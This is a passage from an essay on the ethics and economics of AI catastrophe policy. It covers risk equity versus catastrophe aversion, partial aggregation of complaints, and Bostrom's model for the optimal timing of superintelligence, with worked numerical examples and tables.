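All these calculations assume that the assessor can put a precise probability on each scenario. For AI catastrophes, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. One cautious approach is to average the lowest and highest expected values that fit the evidence, giving more weight to the lowest. Its defenders argue that rationality doesn't require inventing precise probabilities, and that a policymaker who lacks them may reasonably be cautious, as many citizens are in their own lives.

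Suppose the probability of scenario 1 lies somewhere between 20 and 80 percent, and the assessor gives the lowest expected value a weight of 0.6 and the highest a weight of 0.4. Under Y, North's expected well-being lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so its cautious value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. South's is 0.40. The ex ante score of Y falls from 1.38 to 1.29, while X still scores 1 because each region fares the same in both scenarios under X. Uncertainty therefore weakens the ex ante case for Y, but Y still scores higher than X.

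Caution can also strengthen the case for equality. An even chance of 1 or 0 is better for a region than a certain 0.45. But if the region's chance of getting 1 could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the gamble's cautious value is 0.44, so the guaranteed 0.45 is better. A policy that guaranteed both regions 0.45 would then remove the inequality and also improve everyone's prospects.

An ex post assessor can rank X above Y without estimating any probabilities, because X is at least as good in each scenario. This is a considerable advantage when experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But in other choices, caution about unknown probabilities can make unaffected scenarios relevant again, even under ex post evaluation.

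Suppose scenario a has a known probability of one third, while b and c share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. One safeguard saves a region in a, and a second saves it in b. If catastrophe strikes the region in c with either safeguard, the first gives a known one-third chance of safety. The second gives a chance between zero and two thirds, which is worth 0.27 under the same cautious weights, so the first is better. If the region is safe in c with either safeguard, the second gives a known two-thirds chance of safety. The first gives a chance between one third and one, which is worth 0.6, so the second is better. The cautious assessor therefore has to know what happens in c before choosing, even though neither safeguard makes any difference there.

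## Spreading a risk or concentrating it

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a coin toss to save both regions or neither is as good as a coin toss to save only North or only South. But with the first toss everyone may die, while with the second exactly half the population is certain to survive.

Many people care whether a risk is spread or concentrated, but they don't always prefer the same one. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 25 percent chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they share a plane, they will probably all live, and if it crashes, none of them will be left to grieve.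 But the American president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash can't kill both.

### Keeney's conflict

Risk equity is a preference for equalising people's chances of being harmed. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for less variation in the number of victims when the expected number is fixed. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that the two conflict. The proof assumes that individual risks are independent, so one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chance of dying.

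Suppose a government is dividing protection among three people. It can make two of them completely safe and leave the third to die, or it can give each of them a two-thirds chance of survival. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. With equal chances, however, the actual number depends on how the three risks are correlated.

| Arrangement | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Three deaths |
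|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people safe, one doomed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chances, independent risks | 8/27 | 12/27 | 6/27 | 1/27 |
| Equal chances, perfectly correlated risks | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Equal chances, one victim chosen by lot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When risks are independent, equalizing them creates a chance of two or three deaths. For example, if two people's chances of dying are 50 and 25 percent, the chance that both die is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 percent. If each has a 37.5 percent chance instead, this rises to 14.1 percent, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as they get closer together. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, so exactly one death becomes less likely.

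Drawing lots removes the conflict. Each person has a two-thirds chance of survival, and exactly one always dies. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich work out when this is possible. For two people, equalising the risks makes the number of deaths less predictable only if the correlation between the risks afterwards is above a certain threshold, which it always is if the correlation stays the same or rises. In the two-person example, the threshold is about −0.07. At a correlation of −0.6, the lowest possible, the two people never die together, and equalising their risks makes the number of deaths more predictable.

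For larger groups, Bernard and colleagues find that the number of deaths is most predictable when it can only be one of the two whole numbers on either side of the average. With an average of 1.25, for instance, there would be a 75 percent chance of one death and a 25 percent chance of two. If the average is a whole number, the number of deaths can be certain. They find that the number of deaths is most spread out when nobody dies unless everyone at higher risk dies too.

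Sometimes a danger cannot kill everyone it threatens. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a hurricane that may destroy one of two equally large cities, but not both. A government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, or halve the risk to each. The chance that half the population dies is the same either way, so the government can equalize the risk without increasing the overall danger.

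Technology can have the opposite effect. Bernard and colleagues imagine a navigation system that makes good and bad drivers equally safe, but has a software bug that could crash every car on the same day. An AI system that gave every hospital equally good diagnoses could also make the hospitals' mistakes coincide.

### When nobody knows how the risks go together

A government may have a fair idea of each person's risk but little idea of how the risks are correlated. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner protecting buildings against earthquakes. The number that collapse together depends on the epicentre and the soil, which are hard to predict.

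They prove that making people's chances more equal allows a wider range of probability distributions for the total number of deaths. More exactly, one division of protection is at least as equal as another if and only if it allows every distribution of total deaths that the other allows. The theorem assumes that each person either lives or dies, and that the planner knows everyone's chance of survival but nothing about how their deaths are correlated. In the three-person case, exactly one person is certain to die under the unequal division. The equal division allows any distribution with an average of one death, including those in the last three rows of the table.

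Half of the proof is simple. However deaths are correlated under the unequal division, we can randomly shuffle who suffers which fate. This makes people's chances more equal without changing the number of deaths in each scenario. So any distribution of the number of deaths that is possible under the unequal division is also possible when chances are more equal.

Blanchet and colleagues extend part of the result to losses of any size, as long as each extra unit of protection does at least as much good as the one before. Vaccination can work this way when a population is approaching herd immunity. But the first units of protection often do the most good. Dividing protection equally may then reduce the average loss, which could matter more than uncertainty about the total loss.

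The planner's attitude to unknown probabilities determines whether they should mind the uncertainty. Suppose they measure harm by the square of the number of deaths. The harm is 1 under the unequal division. Under the equal division, it is 1 if exactly one person always dies, but ⅓ × 9 = 3 if the risks are perfectly correlated. A cautious planner who gives the worst case a weight of 0.6 and the best case 0.4 puts the harm of the equal division at 2.2, and so chooses the unequal one. Blanchet and colleagues show that a planner who combines best and worst cases like this will always accept more equality only if they put all the weight on the best case, or if each further death matters no more to them than the one before.

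The conflict here comes from ignorance rather than from equality. A planner who can draw lots for the two safe places gives everyone the same chance of survival and still knows that one person will die. The theorem matters most when a lottery is impossible, for example when every region relies on the same untested defence against cyberattacks and nobody knows whether it would fail everywhere at once.

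### Extinction as a shared fate

Gajdos and colleagues also describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die, or let all four board, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone drowns. Either way, each passenger has a 50 percent chance of survival and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone averse to catastrophes will draw lots, while someone who thinks a common fate is fairer will let everyone board. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, mentions a duty to guard against the worst outcome as a rationale for the first choice and solidarity among people at risk as a rationale for the second.

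A risk of human extinction resembles the overloaded lifeboat. Everyone has the same prospects and ends up equally well or badly off, so neither kind of fairness gives a reason to object, even though the deaths are as concentrated as possible.

Rheinberger and Treich compare how different methods treat a shared fate. The table below applies several of these methods to North and South. A safe region scores 1 and a struck region scores 0. A fair coin decides the outcome in the first two cases.

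| Method | Both safe or both struck | One struck, chosen by coin | South always struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante, with square roots | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post, with square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Square root of total well-being | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The first three methods score each region separately and add the scores, so it makes no difference whether the regions are struck together. Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent favours a shared fate, because it penalises inequality within each scenario and there is none if everyone lives or everyone dies. The square root of the total penalises a shared fate, because losing the second region lowers the score by more than losing the first. Buchak's risk-weighted method also penalises a shared fate when applied to total well-being.

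The choice of method could matter a great deal for AI policy. In a population of 8 billion, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a disaster certain to kill a randomly chosen 10 percent of people have the same expected number of deaths, 800 million. If survivors score 1 and the dead 0, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.9 for the risk of extinction and 0.9² = 0.81 for the certain disaster, so an assessor who uses this measure would rather risk extinction. An assessor who takes the square root of the surviving share of the population gets 0.9 for the risk of extinction and 0.95 for the certain disaster, and would rather accept the certain disaster.

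These figures leave out future generations. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) leaves them out too, since its comparisons assume that the same number of people exist in every outcome. Suppose that another 80 billion people will live good lives if humanity survives, and that the certain disaster would not reduce this number. The expected loss from the 10 percent chance of extinction is then 8.8 billion lives, while the loss from the certain disaster is still 0.8 billion. Someone who simply adds up well-being therefore has a strong reason to fear extinction more, even without being averse to catastrophes.

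Counting future people can also reverse the verdict of the equally distributed equivalent. If people who never get to live count as having a well-being of 0, the certain disaster affects less than 1 percent of the 88 billion and scores 0.98, while the risk of extinction still scores 0.9. The ranking switches once the future population exceeds about 7.6 billion. But treating never existing as equivalent to dying in a disaster is controversial, and an assessor who gives no weight to people who never exist returns to the original comparison.

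Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose an unusually high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. This gives each death more weight because everyone dies together, but the estimate still counts only the 12 billion people alive at the time. Including later generations would be a separate correction, and possibly a much larger one.

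### The value of a statistical life

Official cost-benefit analysis ignores whether deaths happen together. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate this with three problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each causes 200 deaths in expectation, so an agency that multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life will pay the same to eliminate any of the three problems. Sunstein would give priority to the one that could kill 200 million, partly because losing most of a country's population would do more than a million times as much damage as losing 200 people.

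The value of a statistical life is the amount a person would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Adler and colleagues compare this measure with total well-being and with ex ante and ex post prioritarianism. They assume each person has a given wealth and a given chance of surviving the current period.

The table below illustrates their comparison, assuming that well-being is the square root of wealth, that money is worth nothing to the dead, and that prioritarians take the square root of well-being. The middle columns give the value of a small reduction in risk for one person as a multiple of the value of the same reduction for another. The two people are alike except that the first is either four times as rich as the second or half as likely to survive.

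| Measure | Four times as rich | Half the chance of survival | Risk equity | Catastrophe aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | 4 | 2 | Sometimes | No |
| Total well-being | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 1.4 | 1 | No | No |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | 1.4 | 1.4 | Yes | No |

Cost-benefit analysis favours the rich because they will pay more for safety, though in practice agencies avoid this by using one average figure for everybody. The analysis also favours people who are likely to die, through the dead-anyway effect. This leads it to favour equal risks among equally wealthy people if the analyst measures the benefit as the change in wealth that would be as good for each person as the policy. It may not do so if the analyst instead uses the payment that would cancel out the policy's effect.

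Ex ante prioritarianism favours equal risks, but ex post prioritarianism doesn't. When everyone is equally wealthy, each death is equally bad ex post, regardless of who was likely to die.

None of the four measures is averse to catastrophes, because each adds up a separate figure for every person. Adler and colleagues show that an assessor can introduce catastrophe aversion by adding up well-being within each scenario, applying a function such as the square root to the total, and then averaging over scenarios. But the result depends only on how many people die in each scenario, so it gives no weight to whether people face equal chances of dying. None of the measures they examine satisfies both risk equity and catastrophe aversion. An assessor can still value both if they are willing to trade one off against the other.

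Under this kind of catastrophe aversion, as with the equally distributed equivalent, an assessor can ignore the scenarios a policy doesn't affect but must still count the people it doesn't affect. If a scenario's score is the square root of its total, saving North adds 1 to the score when South is struck but only 0.41 when South is safe. The assessor therefore has to know who else will die in the scenarios where a policy works, including from dangers the policy does nothing about.

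### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Most of the evidence suggests that the public is not averse to catastrophes, which weakens one possible reason for governments to be. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, most people preferred the option with the wider range of possible death tolls. Three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

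*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) provided early evidence for catastrophe aversion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants approved of sacrificing one unidentified person in a group of 100 so that the other 99 would live, rather than exposing each member to an independent 1 percent risk of death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the study, however, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

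The wording of a question can determine which option people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the question described how many would be saved, 72 percent chose the certain result. When it described how many would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. In a later version that gave both numbers, 43 percent chose the certain result.

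Some of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich count as evidence against catastrophe aversion may show something else. In another experiment by Keller and Sarin, participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10 percent risk of death, or give 50 northerners a 5 percent risk and 50 southerners a 15 percent risk. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks. Equal risks make the number of deaths only slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.00 instead of 2.96. The participants almost always chose the option they considered fairer. The result is good evidence that people want equal risks, but weak evidence about how they feel about mass death.

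In a survey about the London Underground, 67 percent of the 222 respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. This survey has a different limitation. Because the total number of deaths was the same in both cases, it doesn't show what people think about taking a chance on a larger total.

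In Yeo's experiment, both options give each person the same chance of rescue, so unequal chances can't be a reason to prefer one. A ship's captain can rescue exactly 45 of 50 stranded people, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue that has a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving none. In another version, the captain can save 5 for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving everyone. Participants said whether the captain was morally required to choose the certain rescue, required to take the gamble, or free to choose either. The least common answer was that the captain had to choose the certain rescue, both here and in a similar case about toxic gas. However, only 201 of the 400 participants gave usable answers, and the statistical tests didn't always rule out that the three answers were equally common.

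The type of danger also seems to matter. Rheinberger and Treich report catastrophe aversion in a study of nuclear accidents, which people dread and can't control, but not in studies of road accidents. The aversion also appeared among 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking of their own responsibility for public safety. Members of the public may judge responsibility differently. In one study, participants said they would hold a planner accountable for many small accidents, but regarded a rare large one as bad luck.

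Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 potential victims, and all the choices were hypothetical. People may also find it hard to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths, so a weak reaction to a huge disaster doesn't show that they think its size should be ignored. Answers about a few hundred deaths are an especially poor guide to extinction, which would leave no survivors to rebuild and no later generations.

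## Judging a policy by the strongest individual complaint

The fairness methods of the last two sections let small benefits to enough people outweigh a great loss to one person. Some moral philosophers think this is a mistake. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives the example of a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this would make all the passengers late. Most people think the bystander must stop it, however many passengers it carries. But if being late harms each passenger a little and these harms add up, the bystander should let the train keep going when it carries enough passengers.

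The usual reason for refusing to add up the harms is that nobody suffers the total. Each passenger is only late, while the man loses his life. Some philosophers also think that weighing inconvenience against his life at all disrespects him.

### Complaints and relevance

Philosophers who hold this view compare individual complaints. A person has a complaint against an option if they would be better off under another available option, and the more they stand to lose, the stronger the complaint.

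Full non-aggregation means comparing individual complaints one pair at a time and choosing the option against which the strongest complaint is weakest. The best-known theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an act only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. But full non-aggregation implies that saving one person from death is more important than saving a million from paralysis, which few people accept.

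Under partial aggregation, also called limited aggregation, the assessor adds up only the relevant complaints, meaning those strong enough in comparison with the strongest complaint on the other side. For example, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Voorhoeve, Fleurbaey's co-author on the case of Adam and Bill, has suggested that a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one if a person may let a stranger suffer the larger harm to avoid suffering the smaller one. Headaches are irrelevant to death by this test, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. The loss of both legs is relevant, because a person may refuse to give up their legs to save a stranger's life.

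### Ten patients and a hundred million citizens

Curran applies these ideas to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can fund either a treatment for ten patients or AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and will almost certainly survive with it. The research would cut the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. It would save 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

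On the ex ante approach, a person's complaint is the difference the choice makes to their expected well-being. If certain death counts as 1, each patient has a complaint of almost 1 against funding the research, and each citizen has a complaint of 0.0000005 against funding the treatment. A patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as a citizen's, so full non-aggregation favours the treatment.

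Partial aggregation does too, unless a complaint about a tiny risk of death is relevant to a complaint about certain death. Curran thinks it isn't. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He has to cross and help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A complaint about such a tiny risk therefore fails Voorhoeve's test.

The ex post approach considers whoever turns out to be harmed, without needing to know who that is. It would favour the research if the citizens' risks were independent. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. The assessor can number the possible victims. The chance of a 75th victim is more than 99 percent without the research and less than 0.1 percent with it. That victim has a complaint almost as strong as a patient's, and the complaints of all the possible victims add up to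 50.

But Curran assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. The research then has a one in two million chance of saving 100 million people and otherwise saves no one, so there is no scenario in which it saves 50. The 75th victim's complaint, like everyone else's, shrinks to 0.0000005, which is the same as the ex ante figure. Curran concludes that both approaches favor the treatment. In Curran's view, adding up the citizens' complaints doesn't help, because Arthur is almost certain that the research will save no one and so couldn't justify letting the patients die by pointing to people he expects to save.

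So in Curran's ex post assessment, the answer depends on whether the victims die together, even though each citizen's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same. The danger matters less when it threatens everyone at once, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, finds a similar result troubling. An assessor who considers only the chance that *someone* will be harmed might prefer curing sore throats to averting an unlikely disaster, no matter how many people the disaster would kill.

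Curran's argument depends on the reduction in risk being very small, and many AI policies aim for much larger reductions. In Jones's model, the recommended spending cuts the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point, so each person could complain that forgoing it adds about a 1 in 300 chance of death. If Harry faced a 1 in 300 chance of being killed, many people would let him stay on his side of the road, so that complaint may well be relevant. On Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 72 percent with a verified slowdown and 25 percent with a race. If a takeover would kill everyone, racing raises each person's chance of death by 47 percentage points, which makes their complaint almost half as strong as a complaint against certain death.

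Curran mainly argues against spending meant to help people in the very far future, whom we can rarely be confident of affecting. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, which favours malaria prevention over work on existential risk, adds that any particular future person has only a tiny chance of ever existing. Neither point applies to people alive today who might die in an AI catastrophe within a few years.

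### When to discount for probability

Curran discounts each complaint by its probability before deciding whether it is relevant. Reversing the order would change the result. The citizens stand to lose their lives, so their complaints would be relevant to the patients' complaints and, after discounting, would outweigh them by 50 to 10.

Curran rejects judging relevance before discounting because it would rule out almost any risky activity. Suppose a new flight path would save many travellers time but pass over an island where the one inhabitant would face a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. The travellers' complaints about delay would be irrelevant next to the islander's death, so no number of travellers could justify the route.

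Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, avoids both results by discounting a complaint for probability only when deciding whether it can exclude other complaints and how much it adds to the total. The discount does not affect whether other complaints can exclude it. On this view, the islander's complaint counts but is too weak to exclude the travellers' complaints. The citizens' complaints also count, so Arthur should fund the research.

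The argument for this view starts with a lottery that will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers. Someone can either stop the lottery or save one Californian, Ted, from certain death. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but letting 800 people die to save Ted seems plainly wrong. Complaints about such small risks must therefore count when weighed against a complaint about certain death. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million die, and otherwise nobody does. Each New Yorker faces the same risk as before. If whether a complaint counts depends only on what is at stake for the person who has it and for each person with a competing complaint, the New Yorkers' complaints must still count against Ted's.

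Curran would say the two cases differ because the rescuer can expect to save someone only in the first. But then a New Yorker's complaint gets weaker merely because their neighbours would die in the same scenario. That is awkward for someone who objects to aggregation because they think each person's complaint should be judged on its own.

Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* also defends a form of partial aggregation that adds up risks when the harms are equally serious. This view too favours the research, since both the patients and the citizens could die. So someone can refuse to let headaches outweigh a death without having to neglect unlikely catastrophes.

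### Comparing complaints inside each scenario

Another method is to compare complaints separately in each scenario, discard the irrelevant ones, and weight the rest by the scenario's probability. In the scenario where the research prevents the catastrophe, 100 million people have a complaint about certain death, which is clearly relevant to the patients' complaints. Weighted by one in two million, their complaints come to 50, compared with 10 for the patients, so this method supports the research.

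This conclusion depends on weighting the totals. If the assessor instead recorded only which option wins in each scenario and weighted those results, the treatment would win, because it is better in all but one in two million cases.

The method has a serious flaw, which Steuwer illustrates with a trapped miner called Anne. Money can pay for either her rescue or cures for a very large number of sore throats. Rescuers heard signs of life seconds ago, but there is a tiny chance that she has since died. In that scenario she has no complaint, so nothing excludes the complaints about sore throats. If there are enough of these complaints, they outweigh Anne's even after weighting, and the method implies that the rescuers should leave her in the mine.

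Lazar gives a similar example. Xavier has a 99 percent chance of dying without treatment, and a billion people have an independent 10 percent chance of all getting headaches. Preventing his death is worth a million times as much as preventing one headache, so treating him is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. The headaches count only if Xavier is not ill, which gives each a weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Preventing a billion of them is therefore worth 1,000,000, more than treating Xavier. Real rescues always carry some chance of being unnecessary or too late, so under this method the rule against adding up trivial harms would almost never apply.

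The assessor could instead require a complaint to be relevant to the strongest complaint in *any* scenario. But then a tiny chance that Anne is alive would exclude the complaints of any number of people in chronic pain. Discounting complaints by their probability before comparing them solves that problem but favours known victims over unknown ones. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one of the 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, and nobody knows who. Each person's complaint is discounted to 1/20,000 of its full strength, which may be too weak to exclude small benefits to a large crowd. If the possible survivor were a known person, their complaint would be 10,000 times as strong. Steuwer thinks these failures strengthen the case for ex ante complaints, but the standard ex ante view also favours known victims, as the lottery in New York shows.

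### Many small risks

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no form of partial aggregation can deal adequately with risk. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, illustrates the argument with a long corridor of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache but gives someone else a ticket in an enormous lottery whose winner will die. Pressing one button seems fine, since people take similar risks when they drive to a shop to buy aspirin for someone. But if there are as many buttons as tickets, pressing them all is certain to kill one person in order to cure headaches, a trade that partial aggregation was supposed to forbid. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, presents the same conflict.

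Francis accepts that enough headaches can outweigh the death in this case, because no individual faces more than a tiny risk. Francis points out that people already tolerate something similar, though many find this conclusion hard to believe. Pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, by a rough estimate based on the industry's share of the world economy, yet few people think airlines must remove the screens. If making the screens instead killed several known people with a rare allergy each year, a ban would seem much more reasonable.

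Wu replies that the same kind of conflict arises without any risk. Suppose that saving enough arms matters more than saving a life, and saving enough fingers matters more than saving an arm, but saving any number of fingers matters less than saving a life. A rescuer must choose three times between saving people on different islands.

| Day | Rescuer saves | Rescuer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
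| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |
| Total | 1 life, 40 arms, 1,600 fingers | 2 lives, 80 arms, 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows from partial aggregation, but the rescuer could have saved twice as much of everything. Wu blames the assumption that a series of acceptable choices must have an acceptable result. Other common moral beliefs conflict with similar assumptions. For example, a person may have a duty to suffer one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but no duty to suffer for decades to spare a much larger number.

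This shows that Horton's problem isn't only about risk, but it doesn't make partial aggregation more attractive to a government. Governments know they will make many such choices, and the table gives them a good reason to judge the choices together.

Curran considers a similar case in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing a city of 10 million people, and an engineering project could remove the danger. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but comparing complaints implies that the money should go to one patient who needs an expensive treatment. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, and suggests judging a whole programme of disaster prevention at once. A single project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100,000 people will probably achieve nothing, but 3,000 such projects, protecting different cities from independent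 dangers, have a 95 percent chance of saving at least one city. The complaints in favour of the programme are then almost as strong as a patient's.

Curran admits that when projects are judged together as a programme, a useless project can share in the justification if the programme succeeds. Curran also doubts that work on catastrophic risks can be justified this way. If each project has a one in two million chance of success, it would take about six million independent projects to have a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

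Under partial aggregation, however, a programme doesn't need to be almost certain of success. Suppose the initial risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, and 10,000 research grants each reduce it by one in two million. Together they reduce it by half a percentage point, giving each citizen a complaint of 1 in 200. If a complaint of that size is relevant to certain death but one in two million isn't, the government should reject each grant on its own but may have to approve all of them together. Expected value gives the same answer whether the grants are assessed separately or together.

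### Which scenarios can be left out

A complaint is about the difference a choice makes, so nobody has one in a scenario the choice doesn't affect. In the North and South example, each person in North expects 0.5 units less well-being under Policy Y than under X, while each person in South expects 0.45 units less under X than under Y. The strongest complaint is against Y, so X is better. Leaving out scenario 2 doubles the complaints to 1 and 0.9, so X is still better. But Curran allows that complaints might count for more when people's prospects are poor. Scenario 2 would then matter, because it leaves South with no chance of safety under X.

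Arthur's choice still matters in the scenarios where AI turns out harmless, because it determines whether the ten patients live or die. Leaving those scenarios out would make the research look as if it had an even chance of saving 100 million people.

Scenarios that a policy truly doesn't affect can be ignored under Curran's ex ante and ex post methods, as long as the relevance of complaints depends only on their relative strength. Adding such a scenario weakens every complaint by the same proportion. These scenarios can also be ignored when the assessor compares complaints within each scenario, because they add nothing to either side. They couldn't be ignored under a rule that counts complaints only if the policy can be expected to save someone, since adding a scenario where nobody can be helped makes that less likely.

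Francis's method can also give a different answer when a scenario is added in which the choice affects no one, because the method compares discounted complaints with undiscounted ones. Suppose a death counts as 1 and a migraine as 0.0001, and a complaint excludes any other that is less than a hundredth as strong. A government can save one person or prevent 20,000 migraines. In the right-hand column, the choice has a 99.9 percent chance of affecting no one.

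| | Choice certain to matter | Choice matters with probability 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about death, discounted | 1 | 0.001 |
| Excludes complaints weaker than | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Complaint about one migraine, undiscounted | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Do the migraines count? | No | Yes |
| All migraines together, discounted | 2 | 0.002 |
| Better option | Save the person | Prevent the migraines |

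The government should prevent the migraines in the second case, even though it knows that if its choice makes a difference, it should save the person. This violates the sure-thing principle. Lazar's preferred principle can have the same result, because it also compares a discounted risk of death with an undiscounted headache. With either method, an assessor can ignore what happens in the unaffected scenarios but still has to know how likely they are.

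## A worked case: when to deploy superintelligence

Delaying a dangerous technology can cause deaths as well as prevent them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay would be justified. He is best known for arguing that preventing human extinction matters enormously because so many people could live in the future, but here he counts only people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

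### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. A successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which works out at about 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

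(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 percent. If success would extend average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33.3 percent.

At a risk just under 97 percent, launching ends in disaster in almost every scenario. It still has the higher expected value because the few good scenarios are worth 35 times as much as ordinary life. A more cautious assessor who uses Buchak's method with the risk function r(p) = p² will accept a risk of at most 83 percent, if we treat the 40 years as certain.

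### How long to wait

Bostrom then supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes each year in the meantime. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

E = 40 × (1 − S) + 1,400 × S × (1 − P)

Here S = e^(−t/40) is the chance of still being alive at the launch, and P is the risk of catastrophe at that point. The first term covers the years before the launch, and the second covers the years after it.

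Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait is 8.1 months. If it is 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch. The harm from waiting another year would therefore roughly equal the benefit.

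Slower safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 1.7 years if research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year. If research removes only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared as a forum post, where a reader objected that people could redo the calculation every year and postpone the launch forever. In this model they wouldn't, because the risk falls as they wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the calculation gives a wait of 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45 percent and the wait is 8.4 years. Bostrom does worry about a different kind of endless delay. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

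### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

The next three additions move the best date in different directions. Each row of the table keeps the additions above it.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20%, falling by 10% a year | Initial risk 50%, falling by 10% a year | Initial risk 50%, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
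| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means valuing years less the further away they are. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

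If superintelligence also makes each year of life twice as good, the benefit of a successful launch grows and the best waits get shorter. This effect is limited, because a larger benefit also gives people more reason to make sure they get it. Even if life after the launch is ten times as good, the best wait in the middle column is still 4.1 years.

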